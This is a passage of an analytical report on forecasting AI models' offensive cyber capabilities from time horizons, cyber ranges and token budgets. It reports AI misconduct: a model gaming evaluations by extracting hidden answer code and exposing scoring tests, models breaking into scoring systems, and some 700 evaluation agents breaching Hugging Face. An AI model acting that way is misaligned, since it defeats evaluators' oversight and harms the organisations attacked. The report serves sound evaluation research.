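If the frontier's doubling time fell from eight months in 2025 to 4.7 months in 2026, the ratio of frontier to open-weight time horizons went from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8, and open-weight models did not catch up. If the faster pace had already begun in late 2024, as seems more likely, the ratio fell and open-weight models caught up somewhat. Converting the lag in months to a ratio of horizons is rough because AISI matched models on success rates and range steps, not horizons.

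The lag in months matters more to defenders than the ratio, because it measures how much time they have to prepare. But it describes how quickly open-weight models matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. When AISI published the result, neither of the two open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI says the result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will.

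The comparison also gives both models the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could buy far more attempts with the open-weight model, so the lag at equal cost may be shorter.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their joint assessment (CAISI, 2026) does not give a lag in months, and the results show why one would be hard to state.

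On The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On average, the closed models reached step 28.5, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that no publicly released model had completed the range before April 2026. Counting from the first completion would therefore put Kimi K3 only about three months behind, despite this gap in performance.

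The gap was wider still on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

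CAISI also places models on a single capability scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, and plots them by release date. Kimi K3's lag could be read off that chart as a horizontal distance, but its position has a much larger margin of error because CAISI had only ExploitBench results for it and used a wider range of tasks for every other model.

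## Errors in the task times and the shortage of long tasks

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks. Researchers get these times by timing experts, asking experts for estimates, estimating with an AI model's help, or looking up how long the first team took to solve the task in a competition. All four methods produce errors, but only some of those errors change the doubling time.

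### Where the human times come from

Timing experts is the most direct method, but an attempt that ends without a solution gives no solve time. In METR's original software study, professionals succeeded in 95% of their attempts at tasks lasting seconds but only 51% at longer ones. METR averaged only the successful attempts, which excluded people who would have needed another day. This happened mostly on the long tasks, so the recorded times for those tasks are probably too short. The same can happen with hacking tasks. In the trials behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without expert skills found the harder CTFs very difficult even with eight hours and an AI chatbot.

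The times also depend on who counts as an expert. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares solve times on the same CTFs by skill level. On one, beginners averaged 3.0 hours and experts 0.62 hours. The experts' standard deviation was 0.53 hours, nearly as large as their average. METR found even larger differences in software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers.

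Expert estimates are cheaper than timing people doing the work, and AISI uses them for nearly two-thirds of its tasks. Estimators tend to imagine the work going smoothly. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling, a finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the tasks averaged more than 18. They needed only about seven hours for one type of model, partly because they had just built similar ones.

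For the AI-assisted estimates in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters set reference times by hand, had Claude Opus 4 estimate times for a batch of tasks, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He is not a security specialist, so he relied on the model more as the tasks got longer and harder.

AI estimates of task times may be too long. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times for the CTFs in Cybench. Both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but gave consistently longer times than the competition records. Some of the difference arises because the prompt asked how long an experienced researcher would take working alone, while the records show how long the fastest team took.

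These competition records are called first-blood times, and Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) uses them for all 40 of its tasks. They are usually much shorter than a typical expert's time, because they come from the fastest of many teams and team members can divide up the work. If teams' times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the median, the fastest of 100 teams would take about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of 1,000 just over a tenth. A difference that large could account for most of the tenfold gap that Peters found between hacking and software.

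First-blood times can also be too long, because the clock starts when the competition opens rather than when a team begins the task. In a contest described by Anthropic, Claude started 32 minutes late. It would have placed 22nd of 161 teams had it started on time, and it kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. If AI entrants become faster than people, organisers will have to record human solves separately to keep a measure of human solve times.

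Combining methods can expose some of these errors. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-blood times where available.

### Which errors change the doubling time

Suppose that the recorded time for a task is related to its true time by

recorded time = c × (true time)^g

If g is 1, every time is wrong by the same factor, c, which leaves the doubling time unchanged.

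If g differs from 1, the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Taking logarithms turns the equation into

log₂(recorded time) = log₂ c + g × log₂(true time)

Each doubling of the true horizon now adds g doublings to the recorded one, so if the true horizon doubles every d months, the recorded horizon doubles every d/g months. With g = 0.8, a true doubling time of five months appears as 6.25 months.

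A g of 0.8 requires large errors on long tasks. An estimator who was right about one-minute tasks would have to estimate 2.3 hours for eight-hour tasks. The finance estimates were much closer. Someone who was right about one-minute tasks and estimated 12.5 hours for 18-hour tasks would have a g of 0.95, which changes five months to 5.3.

Neither checking the fit nor bootstrapping will reveal this kind of error. If the logistic curve fits the true times, it fits the recorded times equally well, with slope b/g instead of b.

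Leaving out failed attempts shortens the recorded times of long tasks most, which pushes g below 1 and makes progress look slower than it is. Using AI estimates of task times may have the same effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Liu and colleagues found that the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fell in too narrow a range and barely separated the longer tasks from the rest.

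Errors in expert estimates can also make the horizon appear to grow faster than it does. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified using the benchmark's own time estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too short mainly for the easiest problems, which makes g greater than 1. If this error explained the whole difference between the two doubling times, g would be about 2.

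Peters's times may have a milder version of this problem, since Lyptus gave the easy tasks much longer times than he did. If Lyptus's times were right and the tasks were comparable, comparing the two studies' ranges, from the shortest terminal task to the longest university CTF, gives a g of about 1.17 for Peters. Correcting for this would lengthen his doubling time from 5 months to 5.9.

Random errors in the task times matter less, but they make the trend slightly too steep. Some of the longest recorded times are too long by chance. Strong models do better on these tasks than the recorded times would suggest, so their estimated horizons are too long. Similarly, some of the shortest recorded times are too short by chance, which makes weak models' estimated horizons too short. If task lengths in a suite have a standard deviation of four doublings and the errors have a standard deviation of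 one doubling, a five-month doubling time appears as 4.7 months.

### Inferring human time from model results

*BRIDGE* estimates task times without timing anyone. It uses a task's difficulty for models as a clue to its length, because tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models.

Liu and colleagues collected the successes and failures of many models on METR's 170 tasks, Cybench and three other benchmarks. They then fitted a model from educational testing, called item response theory, in which the chance of success is

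P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(A − q)))

Here A is the model's ability, q is the task's difficulty, and s is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three from the results alone, without human times. It doesn't need every model to attempt every task. The results covered 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, and removing 70% of those results barely changed the difficulty ranking of the tasks.

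The difficulties have no natural unit, so the next step converts them to time. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with q, and the fit explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The same conversion can be used to estimate how long a person would take on a task from another benchmark.

The conversion did not use Cybench's first-blood times, so they can be used to test its estimates. The estimates fell between half and double the first-blood time for 92.3% of the tasks compared, but they explained only 45% of the variation in those times. Both figures can be true if most of the tasks had fairly similar times, because a rough estimate would then often be within a factor of two.

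The test also left out every task that none of the models had solved. The results show only that such a task is too hard for the models tested, so they can't give a reliable estimate of its difficulty. The method therefore can't estimate times for tasks too hard for current models, and those are the times forecasters most need.

The match with first-blood times is a little suspicious. The conversion is based on the times of METR's hired professionals, so it should give longer times than the fastest competition team needed. CTFs may be easier for models than software tasks that take a person equally long, perhaps because the models' training data included published solutions, and this could shorten the estimates enough to cancel the difference. Leaving out the unsolved tasks may also have removed those whose times *BRIDGE* would have overestimated most.

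Liu and colleagues used the method to estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. They treat the agreement with METR as independent support, but it is only partly independent because METR's human times set the scale. If METR's g were 0.8, the converted times would have the same error. They don't report a separate trend for hacking. In cyber forecasting, the method is most useful for filling in missing times on moderately difficult tasks and finding tasks whose recorded times look wrong.

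### What happens when a model solves the longest tasks

Even perfectly accurate task times can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the longest task it attempted. AISI's narrow cyber suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

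This is a ceiling effect, which makes the upper end of a horizon estimate almost arbitrary. To see why, suppose that all six tasks take ten hours, that success on one is independent of success on the others, and that the success curve has a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples. The chance of solving all six then depends on the model's 50% horizon as follows:

| 50% horizon | Chance of solving all six |
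|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% |
| 20 hours | 7% |
| 40 hours | 21% |
| 80 hours | 40% |
| 160 hours | 59% |
| 320 hours | 75% |

A perfect score makes a ten-hour horizon unlikely, so it gives a rough lower bound. But the chance of a perfect score keeps rising towards 100% as the horizon grows, so a longer horizon always fits better and the data give no upper bound. If the model had failed one of the six tasks, the best-fitting horizon would be about 64 hours, because a much longer one would make that failure too unlikely.

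Failures on shorter tasks can also provide an upper bound, but not a firm one if there are only a few failures. If a model failed three tasks in a suite of 96, nearly 5% of bootstrap resamples would leave out all three. Only 2.5% of resamples lie above the top of a 95% interval, so the top would come from resamples in which the model failed nothing, and its value would depend on how the fitting method handles a perfect score.

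AISI reports large upper error bars for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its tasks are too short to show how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones. It also has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. If those tasks really take half or twice as long as estimated, the lower bound would move by up to a factor of two.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 2,400 hours, almost as many as all the attempts in METR's original study took, and many of their attempts would probably fail.

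Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or steeply with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks reach. If difficulty levelled off there, as they found it does between 2 and 30 minutes, AI progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

### Solutions in the training data

A model that has learned a task's solution needs less skill to solve it, so the human time overstates how hard the task is for that model. Stanford CRFM took Cybench's tasks from recent competitions, but this limits the problem only for models trained before players published their solutions.

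Peters cites analyses in which this kind of contamination raised accuracy by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and barely affected it on others. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 64% on tasks near its horizon nearly doubles the horizon.

If contamination helps old and new models equally, the doubling time stays the same. The trend is most distorted if the newest models gain the full amount and the oldest gain nothing. A two-year series with a doubling time of 5.7 months contains about 4.2 doublings. If one of these came from contamination, the true doubling time would be about 7.5 months. The same error matters much less in a long series. Peters's doubling time of five months, which is based on more than five years of data, would rise to about 5.4 months.

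A useful check for public benchmarks would be to compare each model's results on tasks of similar length from competitions held before and after its training data cutoff.

### How to score cheating

Some models reach the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. This can change a horizon greatly, as METR (2026) found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to score its submissions.

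METR normally counts attempts with detected cheating as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

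The highest and lowest of the three estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the estimate by about 18 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Counting every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure can understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, discarding the attempts inflates the horizon by removing failures that would limit it. METR notes that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so changing them could shift a trend without any change in ability.

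The cheating that the AI Security Institute found in its cyber evaluations is harder to score than cheating on software tasks, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown real hacking skill, even if not the skill the task was designed to measure. The time a human needs for the intended solution is a poor measure of how hard the shortcut was. Testers could record the shortcut separately and time an expert on it, which would at least prevent a shortcut that takes five minutes from being scored as a ten-hour task.

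## Simulated network attacks and real incidents

AISI measures time horizons on narrow tasks that each test one skill, but someone attacking a company has to combine many skills over hours or days, and failing at one step can end the attack. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole simulated attack by itself.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and must take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

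Both networks are easier targets than most real ones. Their designers put in vulnerabilities for the model to find, nobody defends them, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

In March 2026, AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 14 hours, and since April its estimate has been 20 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that revision equals about 2.4 months of progress. The steps also differ in length. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's March paper, equates the 22 steps of its best run with about six of the 14 hours, an average of 16 minutes per step for a person. The last ten steps would average about 48 minutes each.

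### Steps completed and tokens spent

The March paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run completed three.

More tokens helped too. The number of steps rose log-linearly with the budget, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

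steps = a + k × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and k are constants for a given model. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the paper found no plateau. Epoch AI, which reused the data, judged that GPT-4o had stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, so a larger budget may help only models that are already fairly capable.

Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, roughly six more than with ten million. Frontier models had gained 0.45 steps a month at the smaller budget, so the extra tokens added as much as about 14 months of progress. An operator needs no special skill to get this gain, only more money. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

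Better models can make progress that would be very expensive to achieve by giving an existing model more tokens. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining at the same rate, it would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps on average, costing about $32,000 per attempt. Two months after Opus 4.6's release, a newer model completed the whole range within 100 million tokens.

### The first complete attacks

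In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its performance was still improving with extra tokens at the 100-million limit. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

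GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it first succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI reported three of ten in May. By then AISI had also tested a later training checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

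Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore not strong evidence that Mythos Preview improved between the two checkpoints, though the first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence of improvement.

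The two checkpoints also complicate any chart that plots results by release date, because one model name now has two results.

### Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency. The builders did not plant a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route.

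Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and automated protection software runs on the network. The model starts without login credentials and must gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI tells the model the goal but gives no hints.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

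The result has several limits:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the attack, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid or outpace one.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
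- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though still no credentials.

Because of the misconfiguration, the runs don't show whether a model could break into the network from outside. The misconfiguration probably doesn't explain the difference between the models' results, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and still failed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

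Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.

In September, an outside evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection.

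### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Going from no successes to nothing but successes looks like a sudden leap in ability. But completion rates can rise quickly even when a model's skills improve steadily, because small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has n steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(complete attack) = pⁿ

A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each step of a 32-step attack completes 19% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time at each step completes 72%.

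Suppose that each new generation of models fails half as often at each step as the last, and that one failure ends the attempt:

| Generation | Success per step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 26.2 | 67% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.9 | 82% |

The failure rate falls at the same pace throughout, and progress is visible from the beginning if steps are counted. If only complete attacks are counted, there is almost no visible progress for two generations and then a rapid rise.

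Differences in the success rate at each step compound over a long attack, which may explain part of the Zero Energy result. On Irregular's shorter challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. If an attack required ten such challenges in a row, an 85% success rate on each would give about a 20% chance of completing it, while a 100% rate would complete it every time. Compounding probably isn't the whole explanation, because Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

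Some safety thresholds depend on complete attacks. OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A model could cross such a threshold soon after a predecessor had completed almost no attacks, so counting completed steps gives more warning than counting complete attacks.

### Where the steps are not independent

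The published averages show that the steps of The Last Ones aren't equally difficult. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed every step in three of them, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If every step had the same chance of success, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would average about 12 steps in its failed ones. Mythos Preview seems to have passed the early steps almost every time and failed mostly at later ones.

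A single hard step can also stop a model every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If a model lacks a skill that one step requires, improving at the other 31 barely changes its completion rate. When its successor gains that skill, the completion rate jumps. The number of steps a model completes doesn't alone show whether it stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

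Models can also retry a failed step. With three independent tries at each step, a model with an 80% chance of success per try would pass 99.2% of the steps and complete 77% of the attacks, compared with 0.1% with one try. Real gains are smaller because a model often repeats the same mistake, and each extra try uses tokens it may need later. Still, retries help explain why larger token budgets raise range scores so much. On a network with several possible routes, a model can also go around an obstacle, which a formula for one fixed chain doesn't account for.

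Defenders would lower the success rate. If a security team had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps, even a model that never made a mistake would complete only 19% of its attacks. Results from undefended ranges may greatly overstate how often a long attack would succeed against a company that monitors its network. Irregular found almost no improvement in evading detection between GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) and GPT-6 Astra (52%).

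### Whether a few ranges can carry a growth curve

AISI explained in May that it doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons because it had only two. A rough calculation supports that choice. If The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours and the newer Mythos Preview completes 60% of attempts, a success curve with a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 32 hours. With only ten attempts, the uncertainty interval around that estimate runs from six hours to nearly 200. More attempts would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on a different 20-hour attack.

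Pass-or-fail results also reach their maximum quickly, so each range adds little to a trend beyond the date when models began to succeed. Even that date can be uncertain. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, before AISI published any results from Zero Energy, so the announcement date partly reflects how long the range took to build.

The dates for The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy can't form a growth curve by themselves, because the ranges differ in length, type of system and defences. A forecaster would first need to put all three on one scale of difficulty, and even then three points would show almost nothing about the curve's shape.

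Pooling results from several organisations would give more data points, but the organisations score their ranges differently. OpenAI has 15 ranges and counts one as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a range would be counted as solving it 81% of the time. Irregular instead reports the share of successful runs on CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks. That share was 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

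The average number of steps completed is better trend data, and Epoch AI includes it in its cyber index as a percentage. Epoch couldn't include Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average for all ten attempts. The index still has wide margins of error. Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the trend is seven months, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

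Even a forecast based on step counts can be wrong. A straight line from GPT-4o's average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 to Opus 4.6's 16 in February 2026 predicts an average of about 17.6 for April. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which put it five or six months ahead of the line. The same line wouldn't reach 32 steps until October 2027.

Time and cost could still measure progress once models solve a range every time and success rates can no longer rise. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But prices can change for commercial reasons, and running time depends partly on hardware speed.

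### What real incidents add

Incidents show what happens outside a test, but under uncontrolled conditions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and made some of the main decisions, so the campaign doesn't measure what the model could do alone.

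In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The breach is strong evidence that models can compromise a real organisation without an attacker directing each step. It isn't comparable with a range result, though, because hundreds of agents worked together.

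A trend fitted to real incidents would partly measure changes in reporting. Companies may not know whether an intruder used AI, and some have reasons to keep a breach quiet. Developers can report misuse of their closed models, but not of open-weight models that run on private hardware. Even published accounts can be vague. Engadget calls a recent attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions "AI-powered" without explaining what the AI did.

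If the number of AI-assisted attacks doubled in a year and the share that became public also doubled, reported attacks would quadruple. Attacks would then appear to double every six months instead of every 12. Failed attempts are even less likely than successful ones to become public, so incident reports can't provide a success rate.

Counts of newly found software vulnerabilities offer more data but have a similar problem. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations as companies began using Mythos Preview to secure their software. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so much of the increase may come from more searching rather than better models. In curl, a heavily audited library, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and reported four others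 that weren't real.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that models can't carry out attacks, because safeguards, defenders' preparations and attackers' choices also affect how many attacks occur. This weakens some sceptics' argument that Mythos Preview couldn't be very dangerous because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release caused no catastrophe. A well-documented incident can show that a capability existed by a certain date, so it can help check a forecast that put the same capability years away.

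## Token budgets, training compute, data and algorithmic progress

The trends so far all plot a model's hacking ability against its release date. Ability has improved because developers train each generation with more compute, better methods and more suitable data, and users let it spend more tokens on each task. These inputs have grown together for years, so release date has been a good proxy for all of them. If one input slows while the others keep growing, the forecast depends on how much of the past improvement came from that input.

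### An equation with inputs in place of the date

A forecaster can replace the release date with the inputs themselves:

log₂ H = k + u log₂ C + u log₂ E + v log₂ T + x log₂ Q

H is the time horizon and k is a constant. C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. E is algorithmic efficiency. A method with an E of 2 gets the same result from half the compute, so doubling E has the same effect as doubling C, and both have the coefficient u. T is the token budget per task, and Q is the amount of training data that teaches hacking. Each coefficient is the number of doublings in the horizon per doubling of the input. If u is 0.5, for example, the horizon doubles when compute quadruples.

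Trend data can't reveal these coefficients. Suppose that the horizon and training compute both double twice a year, while tokens and data stay constant. The horizon's growth is then u times the combined growth of compute and efficiency, but nobody observes efficiency directly. Each row below fits the past equally well, with a doubling time of six months:

| u | Yearly doublings of efficiency needed to fit the past | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
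|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months | no further growth |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6.9 months | 8 months |

Separating the effects of token budget, training compute, data and algorithmic progress requires models whose inputs didn't all rise together, such as a small model trained with the newest methods, or an experiment that changes one input and holds the others fixed. Testing more models from the same years wouldn't separate these effects if their inputs also rose together. The token budget is the easiest input to vary because testers choose it after training.

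### Giving the same model more tokens

Giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised its time horizon in the Lyptus study from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months. A fivefold increase in tokens is 2.32 doublings, so the horizon grew by 0.76 doublings for each doubling of tokens (v = 0.76).

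*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reran only the failed tasks, which also gave the model a second chance at them, so the larger token budget probably explains only part of the reported gain. If attempts were independent and the success curve had a slope of 0.6, a second attempt at the old budget would raise the horizon by 1.47 doublings, which is most of that gain.

Attempts at the same task are far from independent, so the second chance was worth less than that. METR's results for GPT-5 give an idea of how much less. The model had mixed outcomes on about a third of tasks in one range of lengths. If it solves those tasks half the time, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, worth 0.56 doublings. That would leave about 1.2 doublings, or seven months of progress, for the extra tokens, and v would be about 0.5.

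A better design is to run every task once with a large budget and record when the model solves it. That run also shows whether the model would have succeeded under any smaller limit, without giving it a second attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests of this kind by AISI and Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, with the model able to take another action in each turn. To keep long runs going, AISI added a tool that condenses earlier work to fit in the model's limited working memory, and Irregular did something similar.

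Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The number of steps completed on cyber ranges followed a similar pattern in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Both older and newer models benefited, but the newer ones more.

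These runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per challenge ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and was close to $100 for a few. Testers pay much more in total because they need many tasks and repeated attempts, but an attacker with one target doesn't have that expense.

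An attacker also wouldn't want to keep every failing run going. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra spending goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The token budget that minimises the cost per success is a sensible choice for forecasting economical attacks, though a well-funded attacker might spend much more.

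The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't fully separate the contribution of the model from that of the scaffold. Gains also continued beyond the largest token budget it tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested ten models, from o3 in April 2025 to Mythos Preview a year later, on 71 of AISI's CTFs. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. The models learned after each submission whether it was correct, which is probably realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

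Software results are a poor substitute for cyber-specific estimates of v. In the same paper, raising the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving well before the largest budget tested. More tokens seem to help most when a model can test its work and try again.

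### Newer models gain more from extra tokens

Lyptus took its rerun as a sign that it was underestimating the rate of progress, according to The Decoder. Rerunning one model can't show that, because the slope gets steeper only if newer models gain more than older ones. Testing this would require rerunning models from several generations.

The AI Security Institute made that comparison in its July 2026 post, raising the budget 20-fold from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The larger budget made the trend about 60% steeper and lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold, to about 14 hours, which gives a v of 0.65. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours, which gives a v of 0.60.

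The difference between the slopes shows how fast v has changed. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it grew by 2.6 doublings in a year. The trend with the larger budget is 60% steeper, which means 4.1 doublings. The newest model gained 2.8 doublings from the extra tokens, so a frontier model from a year earlier would have gained only about 1.3, a factor of 2.4. Its v would be 0.3, less than half the newest model's. This depends on the doubtful 14-hour estimate, but the AISI–Irregular study, which didn't use time horizons, also found that newer models gained more.

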